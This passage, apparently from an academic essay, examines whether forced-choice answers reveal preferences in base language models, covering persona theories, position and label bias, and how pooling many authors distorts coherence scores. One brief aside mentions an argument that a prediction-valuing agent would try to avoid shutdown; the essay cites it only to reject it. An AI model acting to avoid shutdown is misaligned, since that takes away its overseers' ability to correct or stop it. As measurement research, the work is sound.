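Fiction causes a further problem, because a character's choices also serve the author's purposes. janus gives the example of a villain whose plan fails through an oversight because that is how plans fail in such stories. If a prompt reads like the start of a story, the model may predict the choice that makes the better plot, even if the character would prefer a different one.

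### A default persona, or no persona at all

A base model has a default persona if P(z | c) favours the same z across a wide range of neutral texts. Some evidence suggests that base models have a default persona that is a precursor of the Assistant. Lu and colleagues, whose work Beckmann and Butlin describe, had three post-trained models play 275 characters and compared the resulting activations. The activations differed mainly in how closely the character resembled the usual assistant. Steering the corresponding base models in the assistant's direction made them produce more helpful human characters and more agreeable traits, so the direction existed at least partly before post-training. But the experiment doesn't show that base models adopt this persona without steering, as they would a default persona. The case is stronger for models like Olmo 3 Base, whose midtraining data already contains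 assistant-style text.

Kang and colleagues found evidence against a single default voice in base models. They took base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models and compared the probability each model assigned to real human replies in conversations with the probability it assigned to its own replies. The two were nearly equal for the base models, as one would expect if they had learned the distribution of human replies. The instruction-tuned models assigned much higher probability to their own replies than to the human ones. However, these tests used conversations already under way, which give a model much more information about the speaker than a bare question does. A base model could still default to one voice when given only a bare question.

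People who spend time with base models disagree about whether the models have personas by default. Some describe a base model as an impersonal language machine whose output contains many voices, one voice or none, depending on the genre. On this view, any character soon disappears unless something like a permanent system prompt keeps it in place. Others say that personas are the default, because a model has to model a human to produce human-sounding text, and that the impersonal manner comes from later training. Part of the disagreement is verbal, since "having personas" can mean having one dominant self or having many characters, and a base model could easily have many characters without a dominant self. The substantive disagreement is about how often a persona is present at all.

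Marks and colleagues give an example in which a model does not seem to be writing as any person or character. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, and it continued them as a fragment of a programming notebook's data file. Claude Opus 4.6 is post-trained, but in their experience such models write much like base models outside the chat format. A model could also continue a forced-choice question as part of a file, and the "A" or "B" it wrote would then not be anybody's choice.

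### Preferences that belong to the network

The network might instead have preferences about prediction itself. janus reports the writer Gwern's remark that people with long experience of GPT come to see it as an agent interested only in playing roles. Marks and colleagues mention a more extreme version, in which even a base model is an alien agent that operates a text predictor for its own ends.

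janus objects that an agent that valued correct prediction should try to make text easier to predict, improve its own abilities and avoid shutdown. Ordinary pretraining gives a model no incentive to do any of this, because its outputs never affect the text it has to predict next.

Even if the objection failed, forced choices would be a poor way to find such preferences. An agent that cared only about accurate prediction would choose between a kayak and a fall in global poverty by predicting how the document would continue, so its answers would match those of an equally good predictor that cared about nothing.

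Mazeika and colleagues make a different claim, that models have values about the world, such as how much a life is worth. The author-mixture formula allows a base model to have such values. If P(u | z, c) leans the same way for nearly every author z, that tendency will appear whichever author the model is imitating. Shared pretraining data would then explain why large models have similar utilities.

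However, widespread agreement among human authors would produce the same pattern. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports that paired choices gave coherent preferences for every model tested, and that these were generally similar across models. The models preferred saving more lives to fewer and human lives to animal lives. Most people who write about such things would agree, so a model that faithfully imitates a mixture of them should show the same preferences. A better test would use outcomes on which people disagree and check whether the model's ranking stays the same when the imagined author changes.

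Gilg and colleagues compared seven personas of a post-trained model in roughly this way. For every pair of personas, a probe trained on one predicted the other's utilities better than the first persona's own utilities did. The personas therefore share some of the machinery that represents how good an option is, but they rank options differently. The evil persona's utilities correlated slightly negatively with the Assistant's (−0.15), and the researchers found no clear sign that all the personas leaned towards one underlying set of preferences. The sharing may also be limited, because probes barely transferred between the default Assistant and a version of Qwen-3.5-122B fine-tuned to be a sadist.

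A value system should also affect what a model does when nobody is asking about its values. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* tests this by first finding out what each model prefers, then checking whether those outcomes work as incentives on writing tasks such as grant abstracts, where forceful instructions were already known to improve quality. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a gap between utilities and behaviour across various recent models. However, it did not test the latest frontier models, and preference-seeking might still appear in other environments. The gap is a problem for the representationalist version of Mazeika and colleagues' claim. An interpretationist could reply that the utilities still predict the models' answers, but would have to admit that they predict little else.

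### What each position predicts

Three of these positions predict the same scores. Whether the preferences are nobody's, each persona's or those of an agent that cares only about prediction, the answers should depend on which authors the text makes likely. Choosing between these three is a matter of what one counts as a preference, and no coherence score can settle it. The other two do make distinctive predictions:

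| Whose preferences | Score on bare questions | Ranking when the text specifies another author |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's, each persona's, or a pure predictor's | Depends on how far the likely authors agree | Becomes that author's |
| A default persona's | High, with a similar ranking across neutral prompts | Becomes that author's |
| The network's own value system | High | Stays largely the same |

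The table assumes that the model understands the question and can imitate an author well. A weak model might get a low score even if the text describes one person in great detail. Disagreement among authors lowers a score by an amount that also depends on how their choices are pooled.

A high score on bare questions is compatible with every row, because the likely authors may agree with each other. A low score is more informative. If the model is actually answering the questions, a low score counts against both a default persona and a value system in the network, but not against personas with preferences, since each author in the mixture could be perfectly consistent.

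Another prediction of the simulator view follows from the game of 20 questions. Suppose a base model answers 500 forced-choice questions in a single document, with its earlier answers left in place. Those answers narrow down who the author could be, so the later answers should fit a single ranking better than the early ones do. This improvement should not appear if each question goes into a fresh prompt. A network with its own value system should be about as consistent on the first fifty questions as on the last fifty, in either format.

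## How a base model answers a forced-choice question

Suppose we give a base model a question from *Utility Engineering*, with a kayak as Option A, a 10% fall in global poverty as Option B, and a final instruction to respond with only "A" or "B". The base model receives only this text, as the opening of a document to continue. A post-trained model would also receive markers showing where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins, and its training has made an assistant's answer the likely continuation.

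Many kinds of document could begin with a forced-choice question. A psychology questionnaire might continue with the next item, because a blank questionnaire contains no answers. A quiz might continue with an answer key, and a forum post with the poster's opinion of the question or a complaint about it. The instruction to give one letter makes some of these documents more likely than others, but nobody has trained the model to follow it. The word "you" doesn't necessarily refer to the model either. In most of the model's training text, "you" in a question refers to the reader, so "You receive a kayak" describes a person receiving one.

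If the next token is a letter, the probability of each letter is an average over the kinds of document that fit the prompt, weighted by how likely each kind is. Suppose, with invented figures, that the text has a 60% chance of being a quiz, where either letter is equally likely, and a 40% chance of being a completed survey, where 90% of respondents choose "B", the option with less poverty. The probability of "B" is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 66%. This is lower than the respondents' 90% only because the text might be a quiz.

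### Reading the probabilities of the letters

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) used a method that was already standard for log-probability scoring. Their prompt consists of the word "Question:", the question, the lettered options on separate lines, and the word "Answer:". They run the model once, take the probability of each option's letter as the next token, and divide each probability by their total so that they add up to 100%.

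Dividing each letter's probability by the sum of the two hides how likely the model was to produce either letter. If "A" has a probability of 0.6 and "B" has 0.4, the recorded preference for A is 60%. It is also 60% if the probabilities are 0.012 and 0.008, although the model then gives a 98% probability to some other continuation. The score is hard to interpret unless the researchers also report the sum.

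In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) report how much probability models put on the two answer letters. They offered models pairs of investment portfolios with stated returns and risks, and for the seven models with open weights, they started the reply with "I choose Option". All seven were post-trained. Five put more than 99% of the probability on the two letters, but Llama 3.1 8B put 90% and Llama 3.1 70B only 76%, which fell to 67% under a different wording. A base model that has had no training in following instructions could easily put less.

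The letter "A" also has an advantage over "B" because it is an English word. After "Answer:", a base model may continue with "A kayak would be nice", and the first token counts as a choice of Option A even if the kayak is Option B. Ending the prompt with "I choose Option" mostly avoids this problem.

### Sampled answers that fit no option

Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, sampled complete answers from five base models and six post-trained ones from the Mistral, Llama and Qwen families. The models read short descriptions of people and rated them on a numerical scale. In one experiment, the models rated how likely they would be, as a landlord, to invite an applicant to view a property. The researchers told the models to respond with only a number, sampled 200 answers per description for each of two versions of the scale, and searched each answer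 for a valid rating.

Base models gave invalid answers significantly more often than post-trained models did. Many of their answers ignored the format, and turning these into ratings would have taken too much interpretation. Base models also tended to list several of the options, as a document about the survey might. The post-trained models' few invalid answers included refusals, for example to make a hiring decision. Less than 1% of the human participants' responses were invalid.

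Discarding invalid answers leaves only the continuations in which a bare number follows the question, and the people who write such documents may choose differently from others. Log-probability scoring has much the same effect, because dividing by the total probability of the answer letters is equivalent to discarding every continuation that doesn't start with one of them.

When base models gave valid answers, some responded to what the description said, though not all in the same direction, and others hardly responded to it. In the landlord experiment, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B rated trans women 0.18 points below cisgender men on a five-point scale, close to the 0.21 points in the human sample. Its post-trained version rated trans women 0.05 points higher than cisgender men. The base version of Mistral 7B also rated them higher, by 0.17 points. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B,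 no applicant attribute changed the rating by more than about 0.01 points.

### Frames and example questions

Ending the prompt with "Answer:" makes a base model more likely to produce a letter, but it also affects what kind of document the prompt resembles. Lettered options followed by "Answer:" are typical of exams, where one option is correct regardless of anyone's preferences. A base model might favour the fall in poverty over the kayak because it looks like the option a teacher would mark as right. If the prompt is an interview transcript, the letter is the respondent's choice. "I choose Option" suggests a first-person chooser but doesn't identify them.

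Another common technique is to put several answered questions before the real one, so that a letter continues the pattern. These examples can convey more than the format. Suppose each of five examples offers a choice between money and a gift to charity, and the answer is always money. The person answering is then probably selfish. If all five answers are "A", that pattern also makes another "A" more likely. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite earlier work in which reordering the examples changed models' most likely answers.

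The examples in the prompt could cover unrelated facts, with "A" and "B" correct equally often. Such examples don't reveal anyone's preferences, but they make the document look even more like a quiz. A practical approach is to score the model under several frames and check whether the ranking stays the same.

Wording affects the answers of even post-trained models, which have a default role. Buchanan and Foster summarise each model's attitude to risk with a number β, where a larger β means that the fitted utility falls faster as a portfolio gets riskier. For Llama 3.1 8B, β was 0.0091 with the original wording and 0.0058 when the prompt used near-synonyms such as "select" for "choose". When they compressed the same information into a terse list, β fell to 0.0002, which is close to ignoring risk. Whatever the wording, the model always favoured a portfolio with both a higher return and a lower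 risk. Its choices were unstable only when it had to trade return against risk, and most questions about preferences involve a trade-off.

### A formula for position and label bias

Position bias is a tendency to pick an option because of its place, and label bias is the same tendency for a letter. If Option A always comes first, the two are indistinguishable, and one constant can represent both. When x is in first place and y in second,

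log-odds of choosing the first option = α + (ux − uy).

Here ux and uy are the utilities of the two outcomes and α is the bias. This is the Bradley-Terry model with a constant added. When α = 0, the choice depends only on the utilities, but when α is large and positive, the model usually picks the first option, whatever it is.

Suppose x's utility is 1 higher than y's, and the bias toward the first option is α = 3. When x comes first, its log-odds are 3 + 1 = 4, so the model chooses x 98% of the time. When y comes first, the log-odds of choosing y are 3 − 1 = 2, so the model chooses y 88% of the time and x only 12%. Averaged over the two orders, the model chooses x 55% of the time. Without the bias, it would choose x 73% of the time in either order.

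| | α = 0 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| x wins when first | 73% | 98% |
| x wins when second | 73% | 12% |
| Average over both orders | 73% | 55% |
| Decisiveness | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Majority of 20 answers favours x | 98% | 80% |

(The last row assumes ten answers in each order and counts a tie as half.)

The utility gap is the same in both columns. Averaging over the two orders stops the bias from favouring either outcome, but it doesn't restore the measured strength of the preference. The bias also worsens the other scores. For three outcomes with utilities 1, 0 and −1, the cycle rate rises from 13% to 24%, nearly the 25% expected from random choices, although the chooser's ranking is perfectly consistent. Post-training could therefore improve all these scores by reducing α without changing any utility.

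Log-probability scoring makes it possible to remove the bias toward the first option. Buchanan and Foster present each pair in both orders, take the log-odds of the first option each time, and halve the difference. In the example, this gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1, the original utility gap, while half the sum gives (4 + 2)/2 = 3, the bias. The subtraction has to come before the conversion to probabilities, because averaging x's probabilities in the two orders, 98% and 12%, doesn't recover the gap. The correction is also difficult with sampled answers. With ten samples per order, there is an 83% chance that the model picks x every time x comes first, which makes the estimated log-odds infinite.

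Mazeika and colleagues assume that always giving the same letter is a sign of indifference, which would mean that the bias determines the answer only when the options are about equally good. In the formula, the bias applies to every choice, so a large α can make a real preference look like indifference. Which description is better depends on how the bias varies with the utility gap.

### Measurements of the bias

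Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues provided early evidence on base models. They tested 43 models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3 and GPT-4, on 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, a yearly survey by the US Census Bureau. They asked each question with its answers in many different orders and defined A-bias as the average probability of "A" minus the share it would get by chance. (In the example with α = 3, "A" has an average probability of 93%, so A-bias is 0.43.)

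Every model was substantially biased toward answering "A". The bias was strongest in models with up to a few billion parameters, some of which gave the same letter almost every time. It was about as strong in post-trained models as in base models. It persisted when the option labelled "A" was not always listed first, so at least part of it is a preference for the label rather than the position.

The researchers then averaged each model's answers over the answer orders and computed their normalised entropy, which is 1 if all answers are equally likely and 0 if one answer is certain. For base models it was close to 1 on every question. For example, most Americans answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past 12 months, but the base models gave "yes" and "no" almost equal probability. Post-trained models' answers varied more from question to question, though for most models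 they were no closer to the census figures.

An entropy near 1 doesn't establish that these base models had no preferences. In the worked example, the averaged answers have an entropy of 0.84 without the bias and 0.99 with it, so a strong A-bias could hide a moderate preference. This explanation is most plausible for the small models. The larger base models had fairly even answers before any averaging, so the bias is less likely to be hiding a preference in them. An even split may also be a sensible prediction, because the "Question:" and "Answer:" frame suggests a quiz, where the letters are about equally likely to be correct.

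More recently, Buchanan and Foster measured how the bias depends on the strength of the preference, though only in post-trained models. Their estimates of the average α ranged from −0.57 for Gemma 4 31B, which favoured the second option, to 1.38 for Qwen 3 14B. They also counted how often a model picked the same position in both orders, which means that position alone settled the choice. According to the formula, this happens when the utility gap is smaller than the bias.

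| Type of pair | Average gap in log-odds | Position settles the choice |
|---|---|---|
| One portfolio better on both return and risk | 6.1 | 0% |
| Higher return against lower risk | 4.2 | 14% |
| Portfolios with equal fitted utility | 1.8 | 42% |

Each percentage comes from 1,260 comparisons across the seven open-weight models. A base model with weak preferences would presumably produce results like those in the last row, even if its bias were no larger than an assistant's.

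However, the bias varies between pairs. When both options were the same portfolio, Qwen 3 14B put about 99.95% of the two letters' combined probability on one letter, a bias of between 7 and 8 rather than 1.38. This partly supports Mazeika and colleagues, since the bias is much stronger when there is nothing to choose between. For Qwen 3 8B, even the sign of the average bias depended on the sample of pairs. Its α was 0.30 for the pairs chosen to estimate risk attitudes most precisely and about −1 for random pairs. A single correction for the whole model would therefore not be enough, but halving the difference still works as long as the bias is the same in both orders of each pair.

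Having the model reason before it answers does not help either. When Buchanan and Foster tried this with four models, the size of the bias increased in all of them, from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 8B.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether such biases could account for inconsistent choices. They asked seven open-weight models, none identified as a base model, to compare every pair among 50 items. The tasks included judging which of two jokes is funnier and which of two cities is larger. They used four wordings and both item orders, and replaced "A" and "B" with random identifiers, which should remove any bias toward a particular letter. In nearly every combination of model and task, the choices violated strong stochastic transitivity more than a single ranking with the same noise for every item would allow.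 The violations remained when the researchers analysed each wording and order separately.

That last check rules out the mixing of different wordings as the cause, but it doesn't rule out position bias. Suppose the utilities of x, y and z are −1, 0 and 1, α is 3, and the item earlier in the alphabet always comes first. Then x beats y and y beats z 88% of the time each, but x beats z only 73% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity fails, although the chooser has a perfectly consistent ranking. The results pooled over both orders are better evidence because a constant bias weakens the pooled preferences without causing violations, though a bias that varies from pair to pair could still cause them.

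### Assistant-style text in a base model's training data

Most of the base models in the census study predate the practice of adding instruction data late in pretraining. *Olmo 3* reports that 6.1% of the tokens in a newer model's midtraining data are instruction data and about 8.3% are reasoning traces, most of them written by other language models. Another 5.9% come from Reddit-to-Flashcards, a collection of about 100 million short documents in seven formats. Ettinger and colleagues created it by having GPT-4o mini turn Reddit discussions of academic subjects into multiple-choice questions.

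These amounts are small compared with the earlier pretraining, but they come near the end of training and have measurable effects. In a trial run, Ettinger and colleagues trained one copy of a model on web text alone and another on equal parts of web text and flashcards. The flashcards raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, from 55.6% to 58.8%. In a larger trial, a model trained on a midtraining mix with instruction data and reasoning traces scored higher on every group of base-model tests than one trained on a mix of the same size without them.

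Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that small models had a strong A-bias because they hadn't learned to answer multiple-choice questions. If so, training on a hundred million flashcards could affect coherence scores by reducing α and making a base model more decisive, without giving it any new preferences. The flashcards could also strengthen the association between lettered options and correct answers, which would make a question about preferences look even more like an exam question.

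It is hard to tell from a base model's output whether it has seen conversations with an assistant. When Ettinger and colleagues left the usual chat markers in the instruction data, the base model wrote those markers into its answers. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49% to 0, mainly because the grading program could no longer find the answers. The researchers therefore removed the markers and separated the messages with blank lines. As a result, Olmo 3 Base does not habitually write chat markers, even though its midtraining data includes about 1.4 million examples from the instruction dataset Tülu 3.

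A blank line after a forced-choice question could therefore be enough to make Olmo 3 Base likely to continue with an assistant's reply, even if the prompt never mentions an assistant. Researchers can test this by asking the same questions of the published checkpoints from before and after midtraining. If the choices are more coherent after midtraining, but only with prompts laid out like the instruction data, the added coherence probably comes from the assistant in that data. Researchers can't run a comparable test on a base model with no published training data or earlier checkpoints.

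## How pooling many authors changes the scores

Suppose a base model answers every forced-choice question with a letter and has no position bias. The author-mixture formula still gives its probability of picking A over B after a bare question as the weighted share of authors who would pick A. Scores computed from these shares describe the pool of authors and can be very different from the scores of any author in it.

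### Consistent authors, cyclic choices

Take three equally likely authors who never waver:

| Author's ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Pool | A, 2/3 | B, 2/3 | C, 2/3 |

Each author is transitive, but the pool prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. This is Condorcet's paradox, known from the theory of voting. If each question goes into a separate prompt, the three answers are independent and the cycle rate is

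(2/3)³ + (1/3)³ = 1/3,

which is worse than the 25% expected from coin flips. Decisiveness is also 1/3, although it is 1 for every author. A single ranking can match the majority on only two of the three pairs.

A cycle rate above 25% means that strong stochastic transitivity fails. Here, the pooled preferences violate it, but no individual author's preferences do.

### An 80% majority

Majority cycles seem to be rare in real elections, so pools without them may matter more. Suppose 80% of authors rank A over B over C and the other 20% rank them in reverse. The pool picks A over B, B over C and A over C, each 80% of the time. The majority ranking is transitive, and strong stochastic transitivity holds exactly, but the cycle rate is still 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%, and decisiveness is 0.6.

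In a Thurstonian model of a single noisy chooser, with equal σs, an 80% win rate corresponds to a gap of 0.84 standard deviations. If A beats B and B beats C at that rate, A should be 1.68 standard deviations above C and win about 95% of the time. In the pool, A beats C only 80% of the time, because the dissenting authors disagree about A and C just as firmly as about A and B. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to all three pairs predicts about 73% for the neighbouring pairs and 87% for A against C, so it is wrong on every pair.

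Held-out accuracy doesn't detect any of this, because the fitted ranking gets the direction of each pair right and the pool scores 100%. Comparing predicted with observed probabilities can reveal the problem, especially when the list of outcomes is long. With a single chooser, the higher-ranked outcome's win rate should rise towards 100% as the two outcomes get further apart in the ranking, but in this pool it stays at 80%.

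The model that Mazeika and colleagues used gives each outcome its own σ, which makes the pool harder to detect. If σ is 100 for A, 1 for B and 0.01 for C, and we choose utilities so that A beats B and B beats C 80% of the time each, then A beats C 80.2% of the time under the model. Three outcomes are therefore not enough to detect the pool. With 500 outcomes, the σs would need an absurdly wide range to keep every pair near 80%.

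### Could any pool produce these choices?

Some sets of choices are too cyclic to come from any pool of transitive authors. Anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. The share of authors with both of those preferences is at least P(A over B) + P(B over C) − 1, so

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

The Condorcet pool only just passes, at 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Its cycle rate of 1/3 is the highest that a pool of transitive authors can reach when each answer comes from a separate prompt, so a higher rate would need some other explanation.

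If choices among up to five options satisfy the inequality for every triple, some mixture of rankings always fits them. But satisfying the inequality doesn't show that the rankings belong to different people. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applies the same inequality to individual people, whose rankings may change from one moment to the next.

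*Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026) ran this test on 20 models, some of them base models. The models chose between gambles with different prizes and chances of winning. The researchers averaged the probabilities of the answer tokens over the two orders and checked 30 combinations of gamble set and question format per model. Base models passed in 28.5 combinations on average, and post-trained models in 24.9.

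The base models could pass without containing well-organised authors. If every choice probability lies between 1/3 and 2/3, the inequality always holds, so a model that chooses by coin flip passes every time. Song and colleagues similarly point out that raising the sampling temperature moves all the probabilities towards one half, which improves the pass rate without making any preference more coherent.

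*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower pass rate for five post-trained models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok. The models read pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing, such as a betrayal of loyalty and an act of unfairness, and picked the worse one. Each model faced 12 sets of choices, one for each combination of six severity levels and two presentation orders. The majority choices formed a ranking in 36 of the 60 sets, but only 13 sets fitted any mixture of rankings.

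Position bias probably explains some of these failures, because each set was presented in only one order. The biased but consistent chooser described earlier, with rates of 88%, 88% and 73%, also breaks the inequality. When Wasson and colleagues reversed the order, the ranking or the pattern of violations changed in 26 of 30 cases.

When each model's probabilities were averaged over all 12 sets, four of the five models now passed both tests, and their rankings were nearly the same. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the ranking from the averaged probabilities matched none of the 12 individual sets. Gemini's averaged choices fitted a mixture of rankings, although none of its individual sets did.

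Averaging across contexts can create a ranking that is absent from each of them. Suppose one context gives probabilities of 0.9 for A over B, 0.9 for B over C and 0.3 for A over C, while another gives 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9. The preferences in both contexts are cyclic, but in opposite directions. The averages are all 0.6, which gives a weak but transitive preference for A over B over C.

Wasson and colleagues call their result an aggregation artifact. That description seems right for averaging over severity levels, which combines different questions. Averaging over the two orders of the options is easier to defend, since it is a standard way to balance out position bias. For a base model, the risk of an artifact is greatest when researchers average over prompts that suggest different kinds of author.

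### Pools that look the same

Even exact choice probabilities may not reveal which authors are in a pool. Suppose every author follows the ranking A over B over C 60% of the time and flips a coin the other 40%. The pool then picks A over C with probability 0.6 + 0.4/2 = 80%, and the same goes for the other pairs. A pool in which 80% of authors always follow that ranking and 20% always follow the opposite one gives the same probabilities. The two pools cannot be distinguished by any number of separate forced choices.

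*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with no coin flips. One pool is split equally between authors who rank A, B, C, D and authors who rank B, A, D, C. Another is split equally between A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. In both pools, A ties with B, C ties with D, and every author ranks A and B above C and D. The pools differ only in which opinions go together. In the first, authors who prefer A to B also prefer C to D, while in the second they prefer D to C.

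Rankings of any three items would not distinguish these pools, but rankings of all four would. Two forced choices would also be enough if the same author made both, because we could then see whether authors who choose A over B also choose C over D, which separate prompts don't show.

Groups' scores are easier to recover from pooled choices when authors are noisy. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026), if there are exactly two groups of Bradley-Terry choosers and the data cover every pair among at least five items, the choice probabilities almost always determine both groups' scores. Groups with exactly opposite scores are an exception, as the coin-flipping author illustrates. Many questions about three or more groups remain open. In a synthetic test by Li and colleagues, a small language model trained on pairwise comparisons did no better than chance at sorting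 the comparisons into three or four groups, though it didn't have the complete table of comparisons that the two-group result assumes.

### One author per prompt, or one per document

When each question is asked in a separate prompt, the model draws a new author from the pool each time, but when all the questions are in one document, the earlier answers narrow down who the author could be.

In the Condorcet pool, suppose the first answer is "A over B". That rules out the author who ranks B, C, A. The remaining two disagree about B and C, so the next answer identifies the author, and that author's ranking determines the third answer. An ideal predictor would therefore never produce a cycle within a document, although its cycle rate over separate prompts is 1/3. In the 80/20 pool, 80% of documents follow one ranking throughout and 20% follow its reverse, so the first answer identifies the ranking,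 and the cycle rate falls from 16% over separate prompts to 0 within a document.

The pooled probabilities don't change. If we ask the three questions in random order in many documents and average the answers, A still beats C 80% of the time in the 80/20 pool. Researchers can see the difference only if they track which answers came from the same document.

Researchers often treat the influence of earlier answers as contamination. *Alignment Revisited* used a separate session for each prompt because models in a shared session tend to stay consistent with what they have already said. Separate sessions make sense for an assistant with a default role, but for a base model, the earlier answers may be the only thing that identifies a single chooser.

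Experiments comparing the two formats give conflicting results. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave seven post-trained models a 120-item personality questionnaire, either one item at a time or as a continuing conversation. They repeated it under small changes, such as reworded or reordered options, and counted how often three runs gave the same answer. Agreement was usually higher in the conversation. With reordered options, GPT-4 Turbo's agreement rose from 45% to 91%. But there were exceptions, such as Llama 3.1 8B, whose agreement across temperatures fell from 40% to 24%.

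Agreement between runs is also an imperfect measure of coherence. If each run drew a new author and kept to it, the answers within a run would be coherent, but separate runs would agree no more often than before.

Sandhan and colleagues also tested how the models' earlier answers affected their later ones, by replacing all the earlier answers with option C. Without the replacement, the models picked C only two or three times in 120 items. With it, the two GPT models picked C 30 to 35 times, while Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B switched to it completely. If the letters mean the same thing each time, a model that only copies letters can give answers that look like those of a stable person.

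Song and colleagues measured transitivity in 12 models, including at least four base models. They compared isolated choices with choices made after the model was shown a record of its ten most recent answers. With the record, the average number of conditions in which the majority choices formed a ranking fell from 22.7 to 11.1 out of 30, and it fell for every model. The average number that fitted some mixture of rankings fell from 26.4 to 16.7. The order of the questions also had a large effect. For the base version of Llama 2 13B, the number of conditions that fitted a mixture ranged from 0 to 30 across ten random orders.

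The drop in the mixture count is weaker evidence than it looks, because a perfect author-guesser could fail that test too. If we change the Condorcet weights to 30% for A, B, C, 30% for B, C, A and 40% for C, A, B, and record the likelier answer in the document each time, the author-guesser gives A over B a probability of 70%, then C over B 57%, then C over A 100%. These answers form the ranking C, A, B, but the probabilities break the inequality, since 1 + 0.70 − 0.57 is more than 1. This happens because the probabilities come from different points in the document, where the author-guesser had different amounts of information about the author.

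The fall in the majority-choice count is harder to explain away. A model that is good at guessing the author and can see the full record should give answers that form a ranking, and the models mostly didn't. One reason may be that the record covered only ten choices out of 20. Another may be that the models copied the letter of the previous answer. Song and colleagues found that models often failed to repeat a choice even when the preceding question offered the same pair of gambles in reverse order, so that repeating the letter meant switching gambles.

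There isn't yet good evidence that a base model settles on one author during a long series of forced choices. A fairer experiment, which neither of these studies ran, would sample the answers, give each option a new random label every time, and count cycles separately within and across documents.

Describing the author at the start of each prompt is an alternative to relying on earlier answers, but it doesn't always work. *PICon* (2026) repeated the same basic questions to persona agents (systems set up to play a particular person) in a fresh session. Average consistency was 0.92 for one group of agents, 0.55 for another and 0.31 for a third.

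### A test for several rankings

Chawla and colleagues looked directly for pooled rankings in the study described earlier, which used seven models and 50 items per task. Besides jokes and city populations, the models compared isotope half-lives and chose which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice. The car dilemmas came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected people's answers to such questions.

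To test whether a single noisy ranking could explain the choices, they ordered the items by average win rate and fitted a curve that turns the difference between two items' win rates into a choice probability. The curve could take any shape as long as it never fell. They then simulated 1,000 sets of choices from the curve, and the real choices had more violations of strong stochastic transitivity than the simulated ones. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

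The test rules out only Thurstonian models with equal σs. It does not rule out the version Mazeika and colleagues used, although Chawla and colleagues include Thurstonian models in general among those they have ruled out.

Their own explanation is that a language model contains a "parliament of thoughts", because it learned from millions of authors with incompatible values and then from annotators who also disagreed. To test this, they fitted a mixture Bradley-Terry model, in which

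P(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ · [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) · S(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)], with S(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ).

Each component k is one ranking, with a weight πₖ, a score θᵢₖ for every item i, and a probability αₖ that a choice is a coin flip that doesn't depend on the scores. The fit allowed up to five components. Chawla and colleagues measured the effective number of components as the exponential of the entropy of the weights, which is 1 if one component has all the weight and 5 if five share it equally.

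| | Moral Machine | Jokes | City population | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |
| Humans | 2.57 | – | – | – |

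(An asterisk marks a fit that did not converge well.)

The human figure comes from the public's answers to the Moral Machine, so in this case the pool does consist of many people. The fit found three components. The largest, with 59% of the weight, favors protecting children and pregnant women. The second, with 26%, favors protecting law-abiding, high-status people such as doctors and executives. The third, with 15%, resembles neither. Gemma 4 31B's single ranking is close to the largest human component, with a rank correlation of 0.68.

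To check for overfitting, Chawla and colleagues held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted their choice probabilities. The mixture matched or beat the single-ranking models in most cases, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine and half-lives. This check uses the size of the probabilities as well as their direction, so it can detect pooling that held-out accuracy would miss.

All seven models were instruction-tuned or trained to reason, including OLMo 3 7B Think. Because none was a base model, the results can't separate the influence of pretraining authors from that of post-training. Running the same experiment on OLMo 3 Base would be a natural next step.

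### Several rankings of the same facts

The components don't seem to be separate value systems, because questions of fact should then need only one. The seven models averaged 2.3 components on city populations and 2.4 on half-lives, compared with 2.0 on jokes and 2.8 on the Moral Machine. OLMo 3 7B had twice as many components for the sizes of American cities as for moral dilemmas.

On factual tasks, the components reflect mistakes about particular items. For example, Denver is the 19th largest US city, but DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked it third in two components, with 29% and 12% of the weight, and 41st in the dominant one. Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion" and reserve "value pluralism" for the moral and aesthetic tasks. That distinction may be correct, but a model could just as well be confused about a moral dilemma. The fitting procedure treats confusion and disagreement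 alike, so the distinction comes from knowing what the questions are about.

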